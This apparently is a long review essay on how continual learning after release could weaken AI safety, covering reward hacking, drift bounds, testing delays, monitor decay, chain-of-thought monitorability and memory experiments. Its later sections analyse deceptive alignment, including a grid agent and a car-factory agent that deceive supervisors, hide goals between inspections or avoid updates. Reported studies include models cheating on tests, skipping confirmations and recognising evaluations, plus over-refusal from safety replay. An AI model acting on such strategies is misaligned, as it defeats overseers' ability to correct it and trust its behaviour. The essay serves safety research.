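In 2025 Anthropic reported emergent misalignment in a model that had learned to hack rewards in reinforcement learning environments like those a developer uses for its products. The model was not learning from live users, but live training can also teach reward hacks, as it did with Composer. However, Composer's hacks were mild, such as asking needless questions, and a model that learns them may not generalise in the same way as one that learns to fake its results.

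The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking in large models is no longer just a collection of separate bugs, partly because these models can reason about how people evaluate them. If so, repairing one faulty reward may not remove everything the model learned from it.

Two later papers suggest that the effect is hard to prevent or detect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) concludes that first training a model on artificial documents does not protect it against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common remedies can leave a model that behaves well on ordinary prompts but badly when the context contains a particular trigger. Such a model may pass a release test only because the test lacked the trigger.

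None of these studies of forgetting, persistence or emergent misalignment trained a model on live users. They show what further training can do to a model, but not how often those effects occur in deployment.

### How values could change in service

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on language-model agents, proposes three ways an agent's goals could change after release. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

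The best-supported way that further learning could weaken safety training is through the tasks a model learns from. Before release, a developer can remove training environments that reward bad behaviour and mix in examples of good behaviour, but after release customers choose the tasks. The essay compares this with human jobs, where people who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time and negotiators may become better at manipulation. It also mentions the simulated student in Wang and colleagues' homework test. Williams and colleagues observed the same process with simulated users, and Composer is a milder case with real ones. The suggestion that weeks-long jobs would teach agents to pursue goals more ruthlessly is still conjecture.

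An agent's values might also change through reflection. Richard Ngo, a researcher whom the essay quotes, uses the term "value systematization" for when an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Some people do this when they become utilitarians, starting with ordinary moral intuitions and ending up caring mainly about total welfare. This may lead them to care more about animals, or to believe that killing everyone would be a good way to end suffering.

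An agent might begin to reflect when two of its goals conflict, as they do if an honest answer would be harmful. It might also reflect when it meets a situation in which nobody has told it what people want, or when it changes its mind about a basic idea such as consciousness. Some developers encourage reflection. Anthropic, for example, says in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them.

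The essay acknowledges that other researchers disagree about whether agents would reflect on their highest goals at all, and it reports no case in which reflection changed a deployed model's values. Whether a conclusion lasts also depends on how the agent learns. An agent that keeps notes can save a conclusion immediately, but under online reinforcement learning, a conclusion lasts only if the answers that follow from it earn more reward than the alternatives. One conversation has almost no influence in a batch as large as Tab's, so reflection would have to lead many copies of a model to similar conclusions, and users would have to reward the resulting answers, for the model's values to change.

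Values could also spread from one running copy of a model to another. Copies already share some information. For example, several Claude Code agents working on one project can read the same file of instructions. In a few documented cases, chatbots have persuaded users to post prompts online that would bring out the same personality in other chats. Alex Mallen, whose argument the essay summarises, thinks that dangerous values are especially likely to spread, because an AI that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass on its values that other AIs lack.

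The argument that a model might have a motive to spread its values through shared notes is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it so far. Faults in shared weights can spread without any such motive, because each update carries them to every user. Notes are easier to copy than weights, but also easier to inspect. In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, predicts that the danger will grow as agents keep more information between tasks. Redwood found that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos was the only company risk report that explicitly discussed this danger.

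### Small updates add up

A developer may try to prevent drift by keeping each update small. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, shows what this achieves. It converts a KL divergence into a limit on changes in probability:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

TV stands for total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of answers. If an update has a KL divergence of 0.0002, the total variation is at most 0.01. A model that answered a prompt harmfully 0.1% of the time before the update would answer it harmfully at most 1.1% of the time afterward.

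When the developer measures each update only against the previous checkpoint, these limits add up. The total change could be 0.02 after two updates and 1 after 100. No probability can change by more than 1, so after 100 updates the limits no longer rule out any change. Tab could go through that many updates in about a week, and Composer in three weeks.

Pinsker's inequality overstates the risk for rare behaviour, so the table also gives the exact worst case. This worst case assumes that every update has a divergence of 0.0002, all of which goes towards making harmful answers to the same prompt more likely.

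| Number of updates | Pinsker's limit on the total change | Highest possible rate of harmful answers, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.17% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.7% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 73% |

A reward that always favours the same behaviour keeps pushing the model in the same direction. Real updates would do much less harm if they pushed it in different directions, because many of the changes would cancel out. A hundred steps in random directions typically lead about as far as ten steps in a straight line.

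For agents, the limit stops guaranteeing anything after fewer updates, because small changes also add up within a task. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (Ariq and Shahid, 2026) derives a bound for an agent that takes H actions and earns a reward between 0 and 1 for each. If an update changes the choice of each action by a KL divergence of at most κ, the average reward per action changes by at most √(Hκ/2). With 100 actions and a κ of 0.0002, that is 0.1 per update. After ten updates, or about two days at Composer's pace, the bound again guarantees nothing, because it allows a total change of 1, the full range of the reward.

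A developer can avoid this accumulation by comparing every new version with the tested checkpoint and rejecting any that has moved too far. A divergence limit of 0.0002 keeps the total variation below 0.01 however many updates follow, so no behaviour, good or bad, can become more than one percentage point more common on the prompts in question. To let a useful behaviour become ten points more common, the developer would have to allow a divergence of at least 0.02, which would be enough for the harmful rate in the table to rise from 0.1% to 1.2%.

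Even a limit on divergence from a fixed checkpoint can miss a dangerous change if it applies to the average over all prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 asks for help with a weapon, and an update turns a model that refuses 99.9% of these requests into one that answers 99% of them. The divergence on those prompts is about 6.8, but they add only 0.00007 to the average, so the update stays well below a limit of 0.0002. On a service that handles 400 million requests a day, it would affect 4,000 of them.

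### Repeating the safety training

Character training aims to give a model a stable personality and stable values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that a company could give a learning agent a little of this training every day, just before releasing each new checkpoint, in a cycle like Composer's. A developer could also respond quickly if the agent misbehaved in a new situation. The essay reports no test of this idea.

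Plaut's experiment provides some indirect evidence. When safety training came after helpfulness training, it worked almost as well as if the models had never trained for helpfulness. But it erased nearly all the helpfulness they had gained, leaving an average of 4% to 11%, depending on how much each stage let the model change. Daily safety training might therefore restore good behaviour but erase what the agent had learned from its users that day. Lighter safety training would preserve more of the learning, but nobody has shown how light it could be and still work.

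### Replaying safety data

Replay mixes old training examples into the new training. The most reliable version in Alssum and colleagues' experiments stores some harmful requests together with the raw scores that the safe model gave to each possible next word. Later training penalizes the model for moving away from those scores. With 250 stored examples alongside the 5,000 mathematics problems, the model complied with 0.5% of harmful requests, compared with 66.0% without replay. Its success rate on mathematics was 22.0%, compared with 24.8%.

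The method also worked when a tenth of the customer's data was harmful. The model then complied with 2.3% of harmful requests, compared with 76.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the method also made the model too cautious. It refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, while the model without replay refused 1.3%. A rival method, which kept the model's internal activity close to that of the safe model, caused fewer needless refusals but failed when a fifth of the data was harmful.

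These results concern supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset. Safety data helped much less in the reinforcement learning experiments of Williams and colleagues, perhaps because of what the new training rewarded. Replaying stored safety examples can restore refusals that training on mathematics has weakened, but this is harder when users keep rewarding harmful answers in situations the examples do not cover.

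### Certified limits on updates

Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the weights that matter most to an old task. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) object in *SafeAdapt* that a large enough reward can always outweigh the penalty. Alssum and colleagues' results support this objection. With elastic weight consolidation, the model trained on mathematics still complied with 44.8% of harmful requests.

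SafeAdapt replaces the penalty with a hard limit, and works like the certified regions in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. The developer first lists every situation in which some action is unsafe, along with the safe actions available there. The method then computes how far each weight can move while the model still prefers a safe action in all those situations, which gives a box of permitted weights around the original ones. After each ordinary training step, the program moves any weight that has left the box back to its edge. Every model in the box is safe in the listed situations, so the model remains safe in them after any number of updates.

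Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli also developed a related method, CertAlign, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*. They tested it in two small games. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid without falling through holes in the ice, and in Lunar Lander it lands a spacecraft. CertAlign was the only method they tried that kept the original behaviour both in practice and by proof, and the agents could still learn something new.

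SafeAdapt would be harder to apply to language models than to these games. Nobody can list every conversation in which an answer would be dangerous, the way a programmer can list every square next to a hole. Calculations of the box become less precise as networks get deeper, so the certified box shrinks and leaves less room to learn. SafeAdapt's guarantee also assumes that the agent always takes the action it rates highest. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so one could give an unsafe answer even if a safe one was more likely.

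Ariq and Shahid propose a looser check that doesn't need such a box. Before training, the developer sets aside some protected inputs, called anchors. After training, a program compares the old and new models on each anchor. If the largest divergence exceeds a set limit, the program accepts only as much of the update as stays within that limit. Because the method limits the largest change instead of the average, it would catch the weapon example above if one of those prompts were an anchor. A developer who chose anchors at random would need about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of including a prompt that occurs once in 100,000, so it makes more sense to choose dangerous prompts deliberately.

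The guarantee extends to other inputs only if they are close enough to an anchor and the divergence does not change sharply between the two. Ariq and Shahid did not measure whether either condition held. In their only test, a small model sorted smartphone sensor data into six activities, such as walking. Unrestricted learning raised its accuracy to 93.0%, compared with 84.4% for a model that stopped learning after the first group of people. With the check, the model reached 88.5% and showed no measurable forgetting, so the check removed slightly more than half of the accuracy gain from further learning. The check also compares each version with the one before it, which lets small changes accumulate. Ariq and Shahid therefore recommend also comparing the model regularly with a version that never changes.

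## Whether tests of one version describe the next

Nobody can yet certify a region of weights within which a large chatbot is safe, so developers rely mainly on tests. Testing takes time, and a model that learns in deployment keeps changing while the testers work.

### How a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate the problem. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives limited and cautious help with known software vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

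Over the next six months, CodeBot might learn more about attacking software from security researchers who legitimately discuss the subject with it. It might also refuse less often. Users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so rewarding CodeBot for satisfying them encourages it to give in. Or it might learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and answer them more cautiously than it answers customers, in which case a new test would be misleading as well.

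CodeBot is a thought experiment, so it shows how test results could become outdated but not how quickly this happens. The essay gives no measurements from a real product, and it describes learning on this scale as still some way off for the most advanced models. Its best-supported prediction is the loss of refusals, which Alssum and colleagues observed after harmless fine-tuning, although Plaut found that safety gains mostly lasted.

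Developers could test the model continuously, but the Oxford Martin essay and Chan both warn that a model could learn to pass the tests. A developer can prevent some of this by keeping its own test conversations out of the training data, though that is harder when outside testers use the product like ordinary customers. Even if no test conversation is used for training, discarding every checkpoint that fails selects for models that pass that particular test, so the prompts need to change regularly.

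### Sixty-seven versions behind

Cursor can release a new Composer checkpoint as often as every five hours, according to Jackson and colleagues. If outside experts spent two weeks evaluating one checkpoint from the day of its release, customers could be using a model about 67 versions newer by the time the experts finished. For Tab, with an update every two hours, the gap would be 168 versions.

Hiring more testers would not shorten this delay. If a new team began a two-week evaluation every day, a report would arrive every day, but each one would describe a model from two weeks earlier.

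How much the delay matters depends on how fast the model changes. Suppose that 0.1% of its answers to one kind of request are harmful, and that each update raises this rate by 1% of its current value. After 67 updates the rate is 0.19%, which would rarely change a verdict. If each update instead raises the rate by 5% of its current value, it reaches 2.6%. Testing one checkpoint cannot distinguish these cases, but testing several can reveal the trend.

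Cursor has five hours to collect data, train each Composer checkpoint and run its own tests on it, which leaves no time for weeks of expert red-teaming. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which takes less work and checks whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way day and night, and that test still works if the laws change. Chan notes that researchers have not yet applied the method to continual learning and that it probably won't be enough by itself.

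A company could instead release new versions less often. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it plausible that companies will keep fast-changing agents mostly for internal use and release snapshots only as often as they can test them thoroughly. If each evaluation took two weeks and they ran one after another, the company could release 26 snapshots a year. Customers would get a tested, frozen model, but the company's own staff would still be using an untested one.

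The difficulty grows when each customer has a separate model. Chan imagines that every company in the Fortune 500, the largest in the United States by revenue, has a model that learns about its business every minute. That would create 720,000 new versions a day.

### Testing how a system changes

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody can fully test so many versions, and propose that evaluators study how a system changes as it learns. Belrose suggested something similar in her reply to Byrnes, but Pacchiardi and colleagues work out what the tests would involve.

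Evaluators first need a manageable description of the system, because its internal state z may include billions of weights, most of which have no obvious connection with behaviour. Psychologists describe people by stable traits instead of listing their genes and past experiences, and Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly describe a system by its behavioural profile. The profile covers the system's capabilities (what it can do, such as help with chemical synthesis) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as refuse or tell the truth). It leaves out particular facts, such as a memorised password, and the system's tools and permissions. A system with a reassuring profile could therefore still do harm if someone gave it access to the wrong database.

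The system's profile changes as it learns. The profile after turn t of session s is b(s, t), and the sequence of these profiles is the system's trajectory. Two copies of the same release can follow different trajectories because they interact with different users.

Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long series of sessions in a sandbox, where the copies would learn from feedback as in deployment. The evaluators could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its own tasks. At regular intervals, they would pause learning, so that the tests don't teach the copies anything, and measure each copy's profile with benchmarks and red-teaming.

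These runs would also provide training data for a predictive monitor. Each example would consist of the system's state at one time, the interactions that followed, and the profile that evaluators measured afterwards. After release, the monitor would forecast the future profile from the current state and the expected inputs, and estimate the forecast's uncertainty. Developers could then intervene before the predicted behaviour appeared.

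Suppose evaluators run 50 copies of CodeBot through six simulated months and measure each copy every week. If no copy ever falls below an acceptable rate of refusals, the calculation used earlier for 300 harmless answers gives 95% confidence that the chance of such a fall during a run is below 5.8%. The 1,300 weekly measurements do not tighten this bound, because measurements from the same copy are not independent. A bound below 1% would require about 300 complete runs, also without such a fall, and would still apply only to users who resembled the simulated ones.

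Some of the necessary tools exist. *SCLATE* (2026) describes software that compresses month-long scenarios for agents into hours while preserving the order and timing of events. *ContinualDrive* (2026) comes closer to testing weight updates, though only for programs that plan a car's movements. It compares a series of updated planners with the one originally deployed, counts the cases that get worse, and reports the worst stage. It also repeats the training with a different random seed to separate the effect of update order from chance. Evaluators could use this design for language models, but they would have to measure many more kinds of harm.

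The sandbox must also resemble deployment closely enough that the system behaves the same way in both. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a system might act strategically if it knew someone was evaluating it. Cassano said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that Composer sometimes recognises simulated environments, so this is already a problem in practice.

### Two obstacles to prediction

A forecast is useful only if small errors in measuring the system's present state stay small. In a chaotic system, they grow exponentially. An initial difference δ becomes roughly δ · e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If differences double every day and the monitor measures the state to within one part in 1,000, its forecast is worthless after about ten days, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Measuring the state a thousand times more precisely would gain only another ten days. Weather forecasters face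 this limit even though they understand the physics well.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are groups of states it tends to settle into and stay in. Where it starts determines which one it reaches, just as a ball rolls into whichever valley it starts above. If every copy in the sandbox starts in a state that leads to the same attractor, evaluators learn nothing about the others. A chatbot might settle into correcting its users or into flattering them, and users who enjoyed the flattery would then reinforce it.

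Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that both obstacles, chaos and new attractors, are plausible for learning systems, but they do not demonstrate either one in a language model trained on live rewards. Both are much easier to prove than to rule out, because one pair of diverging runs can reveal chaos and a single run can reveal a new attractor, but no number of runs showing neither can establish that both are absent.

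Chaos affects estimates across many systems less than it affects a forecast for one. Meteorologists can say how often it rains in June, even though they cannot predict whether it will rain on a particular day next June. Similarly, the 5.8% bound for CodeBot would hold even if its learning were chaotic, provided the simulated users were realistic. Such a bound is more useful to a company with thousands of separate models than to Cursor, whose customers share one model, Composer.

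Developers might avoid both obstacles by using a contractive update rule, which makes two copies that receive the same inputs grow more alike at every step. If each update multiplies the difference between them by 0.9, less than a tenth of it remains after 22 updates. This makes the system predictable, but the effects of earlier experience fade at the same rate, which partly defeats the purpose of continual learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest limiting how much experience a system may accumulate, and adding circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict it. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a companion to the earlier essay on continual learning, leaves open whether any of these measures would avoid the obstacles.

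One objection is that no general-purpose system could avoid both obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that only experiments can settle this, and that evaluators should start with the memory features already in use. A second objection is that developers already fine-tune and red-team their models to explore what the models might do. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that these tests do not cover what a deployed system will experience. They also reject the idea that output filters are enough, because a system may acquire abilities or habits that the filters do not detect until it is too late.

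They are less convincing when they dismiss the older practice of testing a system after every learning step. They say this works for systems with a few well-defined tasks but is impossible for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. Composer is fairly general within programming, but it has only one current version, and Cursor does test it after every update. For Composer, the difficulty is how much the tests can cover in a few hours.

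### Experience can change an agent whose weights stay fixed

Two experiments from 2026 measured how earlier interactions change an agent's safety. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions. The researchers then started a new session, loaded the note, and gave the agent one of 300 simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as a large payment. Each task had a problem that the agent would have found by asking the user or running a check.

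Without memory, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without checking in fewer than 1% of trials. With access to their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of trials and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The effect was about as strong in everyday tasks as in programming, although the agents had written the notes only while programming.

Liang and colleagues obtained similar results with other harmless experiences. Some agents had comforted a user who asked for kindness, and others had heard a user complain that lenient feedback had let errors through. A third group had correctly repaired outdated software tests before trying ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.

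| Earlier experience | Later behaviour | Model | Without memory | With its own notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting a user | Preferred the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| Hearing complaints about lenient feedback | Found flaws in sound arguments | Opus 4.7 | About 1% | 60% |
| Repairing outdated tests | Cheated on ImpossibleBench | Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
| Repairing outdated tests | Cheated on ImpossibleBench | Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

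The notes were part of the problem. A model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. But agents that received the full transcript instead of a note also acted unsafely, in 10% to 60% of trials for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The breadth of a note did not consistently predict unsafe behaviour, so a supervisor would have to test the agent as well as read its notes.

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found that experience can also make an agent safer. They gave seven open models 400 harmful requests in simulated settings such as banking and email, after 0 to 20 ordinary tasks in the same session. The share of safe responses was 9 to 52 percentage points higher after twenty tasks than after none, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, improved from 5.7% to 57.8%, and reached 38.8% after a single task. The safest model,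 from Google's Gemma family, improved from 82.9% to 91.8%.

Safety still improved when Sun and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, so the ordinary requests seem to matter more than the agent's replies to them. The researchers hypothesize that such requests bring out a more cautious "agent persona". They recommend having an agent complete five to ten routine tasks before it serves real users.

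In both studies, a standard test in a fresh session mismeasured the safety of agents with some experience. Agents with notes were less safe than the test indicated, and agents in long sessions were safer, even though the weights had not changed. A developer therefore cannot assume that experience leaves safety unchanged just because every interaction was harmless, or that it always makes an agent less safe.

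The experiments don't show how large the effects of weight updates would be. An agent with a note in effect reads an instruction every time it starts work. In online reinforcement learning, one user's request to skip confirmation would hardly matter, but if thousands of users rewarded the agent for skipping confirmation on minor chores, the habit might well spread to payments and would affect every customer. Neither study tested this. The effect Sun and colleagues found ends with the session, and a developer can delete a note, but reversing a change in the weights requires an older checkpoint or more training.

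Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one small model on examples of safe behaviour. It became much safer, but its success rate on a test of multi-step tool use fell from 64% to 17%. This was supervised training on a fixed dataset, so the result is weak evidence about learning from live rewards.

### Why safeguards lose force after release

Developers sometimes filter dangerous material, such as details of weapons, out of a model's pretraining data. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites a 2025 paper by O'Brien and colleagues as evidence that this filtering is currently the strongest defence against people who fine-tune a model for harmful purposes. A frozen model can absorb only a limited amount about a filtered subject from its context window, but a model that keeps learning could gradually acquire the missing knowledge. Developers can also filter the data a model learns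 from in deployment, although a continuous stream of separate conversations is harder to check than one complete dataset.

This danger depends on how the model learns. A model that trains directly on the text of its conversations can pick up facts quickly. A policy gradient method only makes the model's own outputs more or less likely, and a thumbs-up contains far less information than the text of a conversation. Online reinforcement learning should therefore restore filtered knowledge more slowly, unless users often supply the knowledge themselves and reward the model for repeating it.

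Monitors also lose accuracy because developers usually set their sensitivity by running them on the checkpoint about to be released. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a monitor may later raise alarms about things the system has learned to handle properly, or miss new kinds of failure.

Suppose a monitor gives every answer a suspicion score. The scores of harmless and harmful answers each follow a bell curve, and the developer sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of the harmless answers and 90% of the harmful ones. If updates raise the scores of harmless answers by half a standard deviation, the monitor flags 3.4% of them. If updates lower the scores of harmful answers by the same amount, it flags only 78% of them. The developer can reset the threshold, but only with new examples of harmful answers from the updated model.

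Some safeguards depend much less on the version of the model. A filter for abusive language, for instance, checks for the same words whichever version wrote them. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* also suggests keeping the last tested checkpoint and letting it take over from the updated agent whenever the two diverge by more than a fixed amount during a task. The tested model would then do part of the work, but without whatever the agent had learned since that checkpoint. The essay describes this as a research idea of uncertain promise.

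### Whether written reasoning stays informative

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor that reads it may notice a harmful plan before the model acts on it. This could be especially useful for a model that keeps changing, because the reasoning might reveal a new habit that no test had anticipated. How useful it is depends on whether the reasoning stays informative as rewards continue to change the model.

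*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score whether a person could follow another model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models scored highly on difficult problems, so the starting point in late 2025 was good. Because the scoring is automatic, a developer could apply it to every checkpoint. Emmons and colleagues caution that the method measures how readable the reasoning is by default and does not replace tests against a deliberately evasive model.

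Further reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning more informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, confirmed that this can happen early in training on tasks with checkable answers, but only with suitable data. Varied tasks and instruction-following examples helped. Models that became better at reasoning did not necessarily become more transparent. Xiong and colleagues attributed the gains in transparency mainly to less varied answers and closer attention to the prompt, not to greater reliance on the written reasoning. A better monitorability score may therefore give a developer less insight into the model than it seems to.

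By contrast, *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that rewarding the wrong thing makes a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor. This applies directly to live training, where Cursor had to correct Composer's reward at least twice. The paper lists other suspected causes, including training against a monitor's verdicts and accidentally letting the reasoning affect the grade. The latter could happen in live training if users see the reasoning and their ratings partly reflect whether they liked it.

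*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) offers an explanation for these mixed results. Training shapes the reasoning to help the model produce high-reward answers, while a monitor uses the same reasoning to predict the model's behaviour. The reasoning serves both purposes only if training happens to preserve the information the monitor needs. The paper therefore proposes rewarding informative reasoning directly, and reports that this made safety-related behaviour easier to predict on three benchmarks. It is unclear whether the improvement would survive thousands of later updates that rewarded something else. A developer who relied on readable reasoning would have to keep measuring how informative it is, and might have to include this extra training in every update.

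### Checking the mechanism after each update

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that interpretability research, which tries to identify the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, will eventually let developers look inside a model after each update. Its essay compares present tests to a driving test for a car that keeps rebuilding itself afterwards, whereas an interpretability check would be more like confirming that the brakes are still connected.

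If researchers knew, say, the 50 internal features that make a model refuse dangerous requests, a program could check those features after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. This check might also give an earlier warning, because a mechanism could weaken before the model began to fail ordinary tests. The essay acknowledges that existing methods describe a network at one moment and that tracking a mechanism through training is "a research gap, not a solved problem".

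Sun and colleagues used a model's internal activity as it began to respond to a harmful request to predict, with more than 90% accuracy, whether it would act safely. This is slightly encouraging, but they fitted the predictor to models with fixed weights. An update might change how a model represents the same request, so that the predictor no longer distinguishes safe responses from unsafe ones.

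A check of known features would also miss any new habit that depended on other parts of the network. It could confirm that the mechanism for refusing was intact, for example, but not detect that the model had started manipulating lonely users. Researchers could begin testing the proposal on saved checkpoints from a model that gradually stops refusing, to see whether the features weaken before the behaviour does. Until such experiments succeed, a developer cannot replace behavioural tests with interpretability checks in a safety argument.

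## Arguments for danger that also assume a frozen model

Some arguments that AI is dangerous also assume that a model stops changing at release. Like arguments for safety, they should be checked to see whether they still hold when the model keeps learning in deployment.

### A model that waits for training to end

A model is deceptively aligned if it has a different goal from the one its developers reward, and earns high rewards only so that training won't change that goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, describes this as a hypothetical danger. Such a model would behave well until it no longer expected training to change it, and would then pursue its own goal.

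The paper illustrates the idea with an agent on a small grid. The developers want the agent to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five runs, and it knows that the developers update it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, an update replaces its goal and it never goes there again. If it goes to A twice, its goal survives and it can go to B on the other three runs.

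Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's goal must extend beyond the next update, because otherwise the model would gain nothing by protecting it. The model must also know roughly which behavior the training process rewards, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. This last condition may not hold if the model keeps learning in deployment.

### If training never ends

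In the grid example, continual updates remove the advantage of waiting.

| When the developers update the agent | Visits to B if it goes there at once | Visits to B if it first goes to A twice |
|---|---|---|
| After the first two runs only | 1 | 3 |
| After every run | 1 | 1 |

Hubinger and colleagues anticipated the case in which developers never plan to stop training. They argue that a model might still find a way to stop it, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the software that runs the updates. Their argument only requires the model to believe that such an opportunity will come.

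Suppose the agent estimates that waiting gives it a 20% chance to switch off the updates and reach B three times. If the opportunity never comes, it can still go to B once. Waiting then gives an expected 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 visits, compared with one for going immediately. But if each update has a 1% chance of changing the agent's goal, waiting is worthwhile for at most 33 updates, or about a week at the pace of Cursor's Composer.

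The argument for deception therefore still holds in a weaker form, which depends on how well a hidden goal withstands updates. Hubinger and colleagues expect such a goal to change little. If a model always does what earns the most reward, its real goal no longer affects its behaviour, so rewards do little to change that goal. Critics reply that gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, which makes it hard for a model to keep one part of itself unchanged. Developers also often use weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that don't help to earn reward. Neither side supports its position with measurements, and Hubinger and colleagues call their own analysis speculative.

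Researchers have debated the same question in online forums, where one argued that learning in deployment changes almost nothing. When a system makes its thousandth decision, it has trained on the first 999 and is in effect deployed for this one. If that decision is catastrophic, a later update can't help, because a catastrophe is by definition irreversible. This is right about catastrophes, but it leaves out how long lesser faults last. A frozen model might keep a fault for months, while Composer can get a new checkpoint every five hours.

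One participant argued that hidden goals are a problem only because developers fix the weights before the system meets new situations. If a developer optimised all the weights from scratch before every action, no earlier goal could persist. The participant accepted that this would cost too much in practice. Current online reinforcement learning adjusts the previous weights in small steps, so a goal from last week could still be there today.

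Another participant pointed out that evolution has never stopped selecting for reproduction, yet people care about many things besides spreading their genes. But evolution works over generations, and people's surroundings have changed much faster. The comparison shows that continual selection doesn't guarantee the intended goal, but it is weak evidence about a model that is updated several times a day.

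### Acting between updates

A model could also exploit gaps in supervision while training continues. One researcher demonstrated this with a simulated car factory. The agent running it valued petrol cars, but its supervisor wanted electric ones and would reprogram the agent after seeing it make a petrol car. When the supervisor inspected every tenth action, the agent made electric cars only at the inspections, so 23 of its 25 cars ran on petrol. When the supervisor inspected every action, the agent immediately made one petrol car, was reprogrammed, and then made 24 electric ones.

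Deception was worthwhile in the first case even though the threat of modification never ended. But the researcher wrote the agent by hand and gave it full knowledge of the inspections. The simulation shows that deception can be the best strategy for such an agent, but it doesn't show that training would produce such an agent.

In live training, an interaction that produces a reward serves as an inspection. Composer's weights stay the same for hours between updates, and users may never look at some of its work. To exploit this, a model would need some idea of which actions will affect its reward.

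Hubinger and colleagues list clues a model could use to recognize that training has ended, such as the absence of updates or an unusually long run. A model that never leaves training would lose some of these clues, but it might not need them. Suppose the agent in the grid can't tell which run it is on, and the developers update it only after the first two. If it goes to B with a probability of 0.6 each time, it makes 1.13 visits on average, slightly more than the one visit it would make if it always chose B. If the developers update it after every run, no strategy can average more than one visit.

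An agent might also preserve its goal by seeking out situations that strengthen it, as one forum participant suggested, or by avoiding those that would weaken it. Avoidance works well against a policy gradient method. As with Tab's suggestions, the gradient for an action contains the factor q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the action. The factor is 0.25 for an action that the agent takes half the time, but only about 0.0001 for one that it takes once in 10,000 times, so even a large reward for the rare action would hardly change the agent. A developer who knew what the agent was avoiding could make it try that action more often.

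### Goals that fit only the training tasks

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a model learns a goal that matches the reward in training but leads to different behaviour in new situations. It requires no deception. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and developers reward an agent whenever the lamp comes on. An agent whose goal is light and an agent whose goal is to press the button will behave identically as long as the button is the only way to turn on the lamp. If someone later disconnects the button, the second agent will keep pressing it.

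Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that continuous learning mostly solves this problem. He considers an agent with a learned value function, which estimates how good a plan is before the agent acts. The estimate may be badly wrong in an unfamiliar situation. But once the agent carries out the plan, the reward function scores the result and training corrects the estimate, so the situation is no longer unfamiliar. Byrnes thinks language model researchers overestimate the problem because they are used to models that stop learning at release.

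He makes two exceptions. Correction comes too late for irreversible actions, such as when an agent edits its own reward function or copies itself to another computer. It also never comes for experiences that the agent deliberately avoids, as a person may refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become someone who craves it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a related argument in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than retraining takes. Developers then don't have to anticipate every difficult situation, because the model can train on those that occur. His aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that does what people want, to the order of

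ρk√T

where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that one decision can cost, and k is the delay, in decisions, before the model can learn from a result. If ρ and k stay the same, four times as many decisions allow only twice the total loss, so the average loss per decision halves. But the limit means little if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is close to everything at stake.

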